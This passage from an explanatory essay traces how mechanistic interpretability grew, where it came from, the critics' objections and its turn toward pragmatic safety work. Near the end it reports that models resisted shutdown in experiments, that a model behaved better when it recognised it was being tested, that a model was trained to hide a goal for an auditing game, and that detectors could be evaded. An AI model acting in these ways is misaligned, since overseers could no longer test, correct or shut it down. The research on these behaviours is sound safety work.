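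MATS fellows and alumni then worked on many of the method's weaknesses. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used models that play board games, for which researchers can list the features a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later built SAEBench, which scores autoencoders on eight measures. Large dictionaries tend to split a general feature into narrow ones, so Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained nested dictionaries of increasing size. Mudide, Engels and colleagues reduced the computation required by sending each activation to one of several smaller autoencoders.

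Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped detect particular information in a model's activations, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Sparse autoencoders had therefore become popular without much evidence that they helped with practical tasks.

Anthropic also recruited from this group, and some of the trainees attracted by an earlier result helped produce the next ones. *Sparse Coding*, an online research list, includes a paper by Olah's team whose authors include Cunningham and Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's exercises.

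### Back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and fellows at Anthropic were developing a new version in June 2026, but some researchers now doubt that the field needed to give up on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), rejecting the car example from *Zoom In*, which he had co-written. He no longer thinks the network was storing the car in the dog neurons, because no later neuron reads it back out. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two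 unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Jasmine Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers. The case isn't settled, partly because researchers have to choose what counts as "one job". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model raised loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

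## How large the field became, and how much of it was already there

Nobody has published a reliable yearly count of mechanistic interpretability research from 2020 to 2026. The partial counts all rise steeply, but they measure different things, and two counts for the same year can differ by a factor of four. Part of the rise came from people who had studied the insides of language models for years and began calling their work mechanistic interpretability.

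### Counting papers

The simplest way to measure the field's size is to search an index of academic publications for "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka did this in Web of Science for *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Elsewhere they give a total of only 24 for all years, so the numbers are rough. Publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", a much broader term, roughly doubled over the same period, from 934 to 1,963.

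This search misses most of the field. In July 2024, a one-day workshop at the ICML conference accepted 93 papers on mechanistic interpretability, four times as many as Web of Science lists for the whole year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases don't cover, and that many relevant papers don't use the term. Searches of other databases include too much, because biologists and physicists also look for mechanistic explanations. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results weren't about explaining neural networks.

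Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a program to extract key phrases from the titles and author keywords of papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. They counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, about one in 200. Their method would miss, for example, a paper whose title and keywords mention only sparse autoencoders, but the total number of papers is known, so the topic's share can be calculated. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic whose share stayed the same would have more than doubled its number of papers.

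### Counting people

Workshop organisers have published a different kind of number almost every time. The 2024 ICML workshop received more than 140 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025). Its successor, at NeurIPS in December 2025, had over 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop.

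Researchers in New England have held their own meeting each August since 2024. The third attracted over 100 submissions and nearly 300 people, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). The university calls this significant growth but gives no earlier figures. Workshop proposals across all topics also increased at ICML (2026), which received 247 that year, up from about 150 the year before.

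The one decent estimate of full-time jobs comes from April 2024, when Chris Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic guessed that the field had perhaps 50. Seventeen of these were on their own team, which had hired ten people in 2023. They didn't explain how they had counted the rest or whether they had included academics. That winter, the MATS training programme alone had about 28 scholars working on interpretability, more than half the estimated number of jobs.

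In 2025 the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast said the field had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". That figure fits Anthropic's estimate if it includes students, trainees and people who work on interpretability part-time. But it comes from a remark in an introduction, and nobody seems to have published a later count of full-time jobs in interpretability alone.

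### Did the growth follow anything in particular?

The main candidates for a turning point are ChatGPT, Nanda's list of 200 problems and the sparse autoencoder papers. The table lists them beside the yearly counts. The third and fourth columns use Khanbayov and Kurban's data from five conferences.

| Year | "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | Papers with "language model" in a key phrase | All papers | Events |
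| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | not given | under 340 | 6,389 | Distill thread begins (March) |
| 2021 | not given | under 340 | 7,875 | First transformer circuits paper (December) |
| 2022 | 3 | under 340 | 8,733 | ChatGPT (November), list of 200 problems (December) |
| 2023 | 9 | 944 | 12,121 | Sparse autoencoders on language models (September and October) |
| 2024 | 23 | not given | 14,399 | Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet (May) |
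| 2025 | not given | 3,720 | 19,800 | |

The number of mechanistic interpretability papers in Web of Science tripled in 2023, the first year after Nanda's list. But ChatGPT had come out only a month before the list, so yearly counts can't separate their effects. Papers about language models in general also roughly tripled that year, and hardly any of those can have been prompted by a list of interpretability problems. The boom in language models therefore explains the 2023 increase at least as well as the list does.

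The count grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024, after the sparse autoencoder papers. This was slightly less than the year before, so there is no sign of a jump. The increases, six papers in one year and 14 in the next, are also small enough that a few research groups could have produced them by choosing different keywords.

Publication delays also make the yearly figures harder to interpret. Redwood's IOI study came out in November 2022 but did not appear at a conference until 2023. Someone who picked a problem from Nanda's list in January 2023 and worked on it for six months would probably be counted in the 2024 figures, along with everyone who had reacted quickly to sparse autoencoders.

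Sparse autoencoders clearly changed what interpretability researchers worked on. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites eleven pieces of follow-up work from the year after Anthropic's paper of October 2023. One is by Anthropic, and others are by people who were already in the field, including Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. A wave of new papers like this can come from existing researchers changing topic as well as from new people joining the field.

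### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

All of these counts depend on what one counts as mechanistic interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both come from the older academic community, found four meanings in use:

1. *Narrow technical:* research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning steps that turn some of its internal values into others and so help produce the output.
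2. *Broad technical:* any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
3. *Narrow cultural:* any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. *Broad cultural:* any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

For the third meaning, they classify a paper by how its lead authors entered the field, regardless of its methods. Authors belong to the mechanistic community if they entered through it or through the wider AI alignment community, and to the older community if they have close ties to the interpretability researchers at computational linguistics conferences.

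Applying the four meanings to four pieces of work shows how far apart they are:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The induction head circuit (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A study that traced gender bias to parts of GPT-2 by swapping activations (2020) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A simple classifier that reads grammar from BERT's activations (2019) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
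| The MATS study in which models contradicted themselves on paired yes-or-no questions (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Many people would call the MATS study mechanistic interpretability because of who wrote it, even though it doesn't examine the inside of a model. For years, hardly anyone applied that label to the study of gender bias, which intervenes directly on a model's neurons.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the field's early work, including work on induction heads, which are only one part of such a path.

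In their review of open problems, Sharkey and other mechanistic researchers, including Nanda, acknowledge that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on this. The field started with a few people in 2020 if the term has its narrow cultural meaning, but was already well established by then if it has its broad technical one.

### The interpretability research that came before

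Natural language processing (NLP) is the academic field that builds and studies software for human language. By 2016, its researchers were publishing detailed studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They mostly examined recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. As transformers replaced recurrent networks from 2018 on, many more people wanted to know how transformers worked.

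The first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing such networks, took place in 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. In 2020 the main ACL conference added a dedicated interpretability track.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted the papers in these tracks at the two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, an increase of 78 percent and the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. The entire Distill thread from Olah's group consisted of nine articles. The conference tracks also include papers that only test how models behave, but even if only a third of the 90 papers from 2020 looked inside a model, the two conferences published about three times as many such papers in that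 one year as the whole thread did.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) gives a rough count of papers on interpreting models that process text. A broad search returned 14,676 papers, and a language model discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving 2,009 that proposed, used or discussed an interpretability method. In a check of 100 papers, 96 percent of those the model had kept were relevant.

Olah's group did not set out to ignore this research; in 2020 it was working on images, where interpretability mostly meant *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Critics had shown that some of these maps were misleading. Olah has said he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that his approach was new and important in that area. When the group moved to language models in 2021, it entered a field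 where others had been pursuing similar goals for five years.

The two communities then had few chances to meet. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, in Slack and Discord channels, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared that understanding models better would speed up the development of dangerous ones. Many NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed.

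### Patching and sparse features, the first time

Activation patching is the clearest case of a method that the newer community learned late. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it on GPT-2 in 2020, under the name *causal mediation analysis*, to study gender bias. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 expects "she" more than "he". They measured the bias as a ratio:

r = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

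They then replaced "nurse" with "man", which changes the ratio a lot, and stored the activations. Finally they ran the original sentence again, with one neuron or attention head set to its value from the changed sentence. The *indirect effect* of that part is

(r with the part swapped) / (original r) − 1

If the original ratio is 0.2 and swapping one attention head raises it to 0.25, the effect is 0.25, because the ratio rose by 25%. A part with no influence has an effect of zero. Redwood's researchers used the same method with a different measure two years later, when they patched heads to study how GPT-2 handles names. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had published a related technique in 2020. In his 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues on how GPT models store facts. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, he classed the technique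 as mechanistic interpretability but not the paper he credited for it.

Sparse autoencoders had also been used earlier, in 2018, when Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained one on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They wanted each entry in the new representation to stand for something a person could recognise, much like the dictionary features of 2023. The later autoencoders worked on activations that change with the context, whereas a word embedding is the same in every sentence. Researchers could also amplify a feature and watch the model's behaviour change.

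NLP researchers had also had some of the same arguments about evidence. Around 2018 they found that probes, which look for information in a model's activations, could do surprisingly well on networks with random weights. A good score therefore didn't prove that the network had learned anything. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control, giving every word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first is probably memorising words, and its score is weak evidence about the model. Years later, researchers ran into the random-weights problem again with the automatic scores for sparse autoencoders.

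By 2023 NLP researchers were openly complaining that interpretability work repeated or ignored earlier research. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked on social media about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that a prominent paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of earlier work, including better baselines.

Teaching probably made this worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, and their examples include a podcast interview with Nanda. Newcomers who want to run a first experiment soon have good reason to skip the older papers, but those who learned the field this way would not have come across Vig's study or Hewitt and Liang's control, and might not have known that such earlier work existed.

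### How the newer community replied

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders of mechanistic interpretability replied that their more detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of models. This is partly right. Earlier NLP studies had described what individual attention heads do, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how two heads work together. The IOI study then explained how 26 heads work together. The reply is weaker for probes, patching and steering, where the older methods were often very close to the new ones.

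According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda accepted on a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023 that mechanistic researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the specialised NLP venues with the same aims. One obstacle to publishing at those venues was the ACL's restrictive policy on posting papers online before review, which it has since relaxed. Later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that they "significantly predate mech interp".

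The field also began to give more credit to earlier work. The website of the 2024 workshop at ICML, which Nanda helped organise, cites Vig and colleagues first in its list of patching methods. Saphra spoke on the workshop's panel. Wiegreffe and Nanda were among the organisers of the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS.

There has been less movement in the other direction. In a talk in late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic researchers rarely attended NLP conferences or BlackboxNLP despite invitations. Research topics have overlapped more. For example, BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark that scores how interpretable the features of sparse autoencoders are.

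### Newcomers and new labels

Some of the growth came from people new to interpretability, including most of Nanda's recent MATS scholars. But academics who adopted the label also increased the counts without adding any research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that academics did this because professors need students, and students were asking for mechanistic interpretability. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noted that it was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Student societies at some elite universities discussed it over free meals.

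The older name had few of these advantages, even though the research was well regarded. Mosbach and colleagues calculated that a random interpretability paper from the two NLP conferences in 2023 had a 57 percent chance of being cited more often than a random machine translation paper. Of the 138 people in NLP they surveyed, 133 considered interpretability research important, but people who dislike it were probably less likely to answer. Academics who adopted the new label therefore seem to have wanted access to its students, money and audience more than respect from their colleagues.

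Andreas shows how the line between the communities faded. In 2024 he wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network". The following year he and Najoung Kim, another academic with a background in computational linguistics, were on the senior programme committee of the New England meeting (NEMI, 2025).

Nobody has measured how much of the growth is relabelling, but even a small amount would distort the counts. If a tenth of the 160 interpretability papers at the NLP conferences had started using the term "mechanistic interpretability", that would have added 16 papers, more than the entire Web of Science increase of 14 from 2023 to 2024. A research assistant could settle the question in perhaps a week by checking, for Khanbayov and Kurban's 100 papers from 2025, how many lead authors had published on the internals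 of language models before they first used the term.

Saphra and Wiegreffe believe the mechanistic community accounts for much of the recent growth in interpretability. They may well be right, but the survey they cite dates from 2023, before most of that growth happened.

### Money, open models, publicity and fear

The ICML workshop's organisers called introductory materials, coding tutorials and easy-to-use software a significant contributor to the field's "rapid growth", and named Nanda's guide, McDougall's exercises, TransformerLens and nnsight. They knew the field well, but they did not compare this contribution with other causes, and Nanda, one of the seven organisers, had written or co-written two of the four resources.

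Funding is the hardest of these causes to separate from teaching, because the same funders paid for much of the teaching. Redwood's courses were free, and grants supported independent researchers, including two of Cunningham's coauthors on sparse autoencoders. Without these funders, far fewer people could have spent three months learning to do research that no employer had asked for. The funders also needed courses and mentors to train new researchers.

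Open models were necessary for the field's growth but can't explain its timing. GPT-2 had been free to download since 2019, and NLP researchers had been studying it and BERT for years before mechanistic interpretability began growing quickly. Newer open models, such as the Pythia family in 2023, made it easier to compare models of different sizes and at different stages of training, but they helped every community that studies language models.

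Anthropic's publicity visibly affected what people studied, as the rush into sparse autoencoders shows, but it is less clear that it started the growth. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made a prominent public case for interpretability in 2025. He argued that it could put limits on the errors AI systems make, and that opacity legally prevents their use in some areas, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain. By then, the field's first academic workshop had already taken place, with 93 papers. Its announcement on the Alignment Forum, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), described the workshop as a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy.

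Worry about AI risk seems to me the strongest alternative to teaching as an explanation for the field's growth. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) names two things that distinguish the field, its strong motivation towards safety and its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. A course can show people how to patch an attention head, but they first need a reason to learn. Many newcomers arrived from outside machine learning because they believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that understanding it would help. ChatGPT made such concerns far more common just as the guides and the problem list appeared.

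The NLP tracks had little help from alignment funders or from courses like ARENA, so they provide a rough baseline for growth without such support. They grew by about 21 percent a year between 2020 and 2023. They added 70 papers a year at two conferences, twice as many as Web of Science lists under "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, 2023 and 2024 together. So a good deal of interpretability research would have appeared anyway, because language models had become important and nobody understood them. It would probably have involved fewer people from outside academia and focused less on circuits.

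The field is also vulnerable because it depends on people worried about AI risk. Some of them, including Redwood's leaders, had already lost faith in mechanistic interpretability by 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the whole alignment community turns away from it, many researchers may leave and some funding may disappear, but others will continue as long as there are models nobody understands.

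## Whether teaching steered newcomers to the right problems

Many people took up mechanistic interpretability because they feared what advanced AI might do, but a good introductory exercise was one that ran on a small model, gave a result within days and was fun. From 2023 on, several critics complained that the field now worked on what it could teach and neglected what mattered for safety. The field's best-known teacher later accepted much of this criticism.

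### Tasks that need no neural network

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published twelve forum posts on the problem in 2023. He wanted to judge interpretability as an engineer would, by whether it helps people find and fix faults in AI systems. The results that would have impressed him were predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs, changing its behaviour by editing its internals, and replacing it with a simpler program that does the same job. He thought the field's best-known papers had achieved little of this.

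He objected in particular to easy tasks. To reverse-engineer a network, a researcher first has to guess what algorithm it might be running. Researchers had mostly chosen tasks for which a person can make that guess, such as adding numbers or finding the name that occurs only once. But people use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so success on the easy ones doesn't test the hardest step, which is guessing the algorithm.

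Casper also complained that the papers gave too little detail on how researchers chose their tasks. If a team tries ten tasks and publishes only the one with a tidy circuit, readers will overestimate how often the method works. In his problem list, Nanda had told beginners to look for tasks they could imagine solving with a simple procedure. This is sensible advice for beginners, but it leads to the kind of selection Casper objected to.

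One reader of the series commented that work on toy problems has often led scientists to theories that later solved real ones. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose which toy problem to study. Casper had also written that the only mechanistic work worth prioritising was automating the guessing. Another reader thought this was asking too much, and argued that it would be enough if human effort grew far more slowly than the network. Later progress supports this reply, since language models can now label features and propose explanations, though people still have to check them.

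Casper didn't want exploratory work to stop. He thought it shouldn't take up most of the field's effort, as it did then.

### Why so many beginners chose it

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers, most of whom he thought would do more good elsewhere. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at the end of the ARENA course in June 2023 were on interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other ones. He had seen the same thing at the ML4Good bootcamps, and admitted that he had pointed too many students towards the subject himself.

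The organiser of that ARENA course disagreed in the comments on the essay, saying that the final projects were meant to give people practice in engineering and teamwork, not to decide what they did next. The organiser said participants had gravitated to interpretability because they spent so much time around people doing it. When asked how the course had changed their views, some participants said they had become keener on interpretability and others less keen, but nearly all said they had become more positive about technical safety research in general. The organiser conceded that the course might have concentrated too much on interpretability, and later runs spent somewhat less time on it.

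Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who rejected most of the essay, agreed that junior researchers probably gave interpretability too much weight. He thought people chose it mainly because no alternative looked as promising to them. If so, better teaching material on other subjects would do more to diversify people's choices than arguments against interpretability would.

### Listing the dangerous features

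Segerie mostly asked what interpretability could do for safety even if it went well. Many researchers hoped to use it to catch a model that only pretended to be safe. One approach, *enumerative safety*, is to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that no feature is dangerous by itself. A feature for guns might help a model plan violence or only help it recognise a gun in a photograph. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking, combine many features that are harmless or useful separately.

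Segerie also argued that simpler methods usually produce results before interpretability does. Researchers had found ways to bypass leading chatbots' safety training without explaining the models' internals. He suspected that the safety community would have been very excited if an interpretability team had produced the same result. To detect deception, he would rather read a model's chain of thought or test the model in situations designed to elicit deception.

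The replies came from several directions:

- Ngo compared the demand for a stated use to asking Galileo what astronomy was for. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before understanding it.
- Evan Hubinger thought interpretability would probably be necessary for good safety evaluations. He doubted that chain-of-thought monitoring would catch deception, because a model need not write its deception down in any readable form.
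- Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind saw the work as a bet on new tools, whose uses people would discover along the way. But he was already losing interest in working out small algorithmic circuits by hand, and wanted more work on practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose own team at Redwood had by then given up on such work, largely agreed with Segerie. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed almost completely to be useful, and in a comment on the essay he estimated what that would take. Suppose an explanation can be at most a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, counting one bit for each and ten bits for each word of explanation, that gives

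10¹² ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 = 10⁸ words

or about 200,000 pages. Existing explanations came nowhere near this standard, even for parts of models that researchers had picked because they were easy.

Segerie later reviewed his essay claim by claim. He had become more hopeful about the field, mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected. He no longer thought publishing interpretability research was dangerous, but he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened what they taught.

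One of his examples had also become weaker. He had argued that nobody learns new facts about the world from a network's internals, and that chess players learn from a program's moves instead. In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and turned them into lessons for grandmasters. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the grandmasters, who included former world champions, felt they had learned something new. He knew of no other case like it.

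### A paragraph to explain a terabyte

The harshest critics doubted that mechanistic explanations of large models are possible at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compared modern AI to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules, and to the mind, which psychologists study without explaining decisions neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. They argued that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model, and that a short explanation has to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

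Hendrycks and Hiscott listed five lines of research that had excited people and then disappointed them. In one, DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the circuit explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. They suspected that the field survives because it attracts people with a taste for neat explanations. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons at once, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop.

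The point about rare cases is strong, but the list is unfair in places. It includes saliency maps, although Olah had chosen the word "mechanistic" to set his work apart from them. The newsletter edition of the article said that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, while the website version correctly says sparse autoencoders. Few researchers expect to describe a whole model in one paragraph. Greenblatt's 200,000 pages would be a better target for the criticism, though a text of that length could still be useful if people could look things up in it.

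Christopher Potts of Stanford answered sceptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wrote that doubting a new theory is reasonable, but that doubting theories in general is a poor long-term bet because understanding causes has always led to new techniques. His practical advice, which Casper would have liked, was to work on problems that matter and not only on toy problems that show off a method.

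### The teacher changes his mind

Nanda had read the critics' work early, correcting a mistake in one of Casper's drafts and commenting on Segerie's. According to his page at MATS, he has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 about *ambitious interpretability*, the aim of reverse-engineering a model completely or nearly so. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He now saw a large chance that interpretability would matter moderately, rather than a small chance that it would matter enormously, and he didn't want the field to shrink.

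His team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would stop aiming for complete reverse engineering. It would instead do *pragmatic interpretability*, choosing a safety problem first and then using whatever helps solve it, even if that doesn't involve the model's internals.

Part of the reason was that the team had come to see a model as having some clear structure that drives its most important behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure but hardly any on the rest. Greenblatt had seen the same messiness years earlier, when he studied how small models choose between "is" and "was".

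The other part was a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and improved their accuracy and sparsity, but nobody knew what a better score meant for understanding the model. The researchers learned much more when they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

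### Removing the thought of a test

The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for harmful or dishonest behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Interpretability had helped repair a test the company depended on. The technique was simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

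The vector may also have contained something related to bad behaviour. If so, subtracting it may have caused some of what the researchers measured. Nanda's team thought this unlikely here but important to check.

In a second example, Nanda's team explained a model's behaviour without studying its internals. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when its priority was clear, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

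### How the team wants to measure progress

Nanda's team now wants every project to have a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that would indicate progress on a problem with future ones. The team advises researchers to ask beforehand whether success on the task would change their minds. If a project starts from curiosity, it recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms they have learned something.

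Anthropic's auditing game is the kind of task the team has in mind. Sam Marks and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most of the teams succeeded. A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won, and its one member in New York finished before his Pacific coast colleagues started work. The game is a good test of understanding because its designers know the right answer. But it was easier than real life, since the teams could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents.

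Any such task can mislead researchers. A detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would pass a poorly designed test but miss more careful deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task differs from the problem they care about.

It also advises them to start in settings that resemble future systems. Toy models and GPT-2 small don't qualify, and a project on them needs an unusually good justification. Most of the problems Nanda had offered beginners three years earlier wouldn't qualify either.

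### The case for understanding everything

Ngo objected to the announcement for much the same reason he had objected to Segerie. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by asking how they would be useful within ten years. He feared that a generation of safety researchers was giving up on fundamental understanding before knowing what it would lose. Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from practical, incremental work. In the discussion that followed, Ngo clarified that his harshest remarks were about other parts of AI safety, and that he considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two reliably good parts.

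Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but thought the community should have seen the outcome coming and blamed its excessive admiration for Olah.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared partial methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI systems may differ a lot from current ones.

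Gao also argued that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature with its explanation, or remove everything outside a supposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. All existing methods score zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to improve.

Gao's best evidence was a project at OpenAI that trains transformers with most of their weights set to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. Redwood's circuit for names had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total. Gao reported that the sparse models could do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person could often understand such a circuit in a day. The test was also stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over ordinary training text instead of over similar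 sentences.

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is real progress, but it concerns models that the company built to be easy to understand. Gao guessed that the method would extend to existing models, but this has not yet been shown. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the approach as a way to get simpler, more traceable models, and its paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

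Others still have high hopes for companies' research on larger models. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and has argued that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient. The interpretability company Goodfire rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. In its *On optimism for interpretability*, the main worry is that companies may widely deploy superintelligent models before interpretability tools are good enough.

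The disagreement is mostly about how much can safely remain unexplained. One reader told Gao that full understanding is out of reach, because answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The backup heads in the circuit for names show how hard that is. Another thought the pragmatic methods are limited, because a model trained against a detector may learn to hide what the detector looks for. Someone with a deeper understanding of the model would have a better chance of noticing.

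Neither side can yet show that its methods would work on a model that is trying to deceive its developers. For current models, the pragmatic side has the better record. However, its favourite example came from Lindsey's team, which doesn't quite follow its advice. Those researchers explore a strange behaviour until they understand it, and use measurable tasks mostly as a final check.

### Did newcomers follow him?

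Nanda's own advice and the research he supervises changed a lot:

| Material | 2022–23 | 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda's suggested topics | Circuits in GPT-2 small, tiny networks that add or sort, single neurons | Models trained to keep a secret, models that reason in writing, side effects of narrow training |
| Papers by his MATS scholars | How networks combine card shuffles | Contradictory chains of thought, what reasoning training adds to a model |
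| ARENA's interpretability exercises | Induction heads, the circuit for names | The same, with more on probes, and with activation oracles and attribution graphs |

The scholars' papers changed at about the same time as Nanda did. The 2024 papers still included work on basic methods, such as transcoders, while the chain-of-thought papers came from the winter 2025 cohort. This is weak evidence about newcomers in general, because Nanda chooses these scholars and helps choose their projects. For winter 2027, MATS advertises his stream with problems such as detecting deception, finding out why a model did something alarming, and stopping models from realising they are being tested.

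People he doesn't supervise have been slower to follow. Some signed up for problems on his old list after he had withdrawn it. In his September 2025 guide, he wrote that he often saw newcomers working on topics he no longer considered productive, and he described small refinements of sparse autoencoders as one of the field's fads. ARENA still teaches the older circuits.

Not all the other mentors in 2026 moved in his direction either. Some MATS fellows worked on mathematical theory, and newcomers at Anthropic studied sparse autoencoders and single neurons.

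A mentor can change a project within a week, while free exercises still reflect what their authors believed when they wrote them. That probably explains most of the difference, though some newcomers may have agreed with Gao.

The new approach uses steering vectors, probes and reading a chain of thought, which all take less time to learn than tracing a circuit through 26 heads. A beginner who makes GPT-2 sound happier is practising the technique that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5, so the complaint that easy techniques lead people to the wrong problems needs qualifying. To turn the exercise into a useful project, the beginner has to change the model and the question.

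### People who moved on

On a more favourable view, the early projects may have been training that took few resources, for people who later did other safety work. If so, it matters less whether the circuits themselves were useful.

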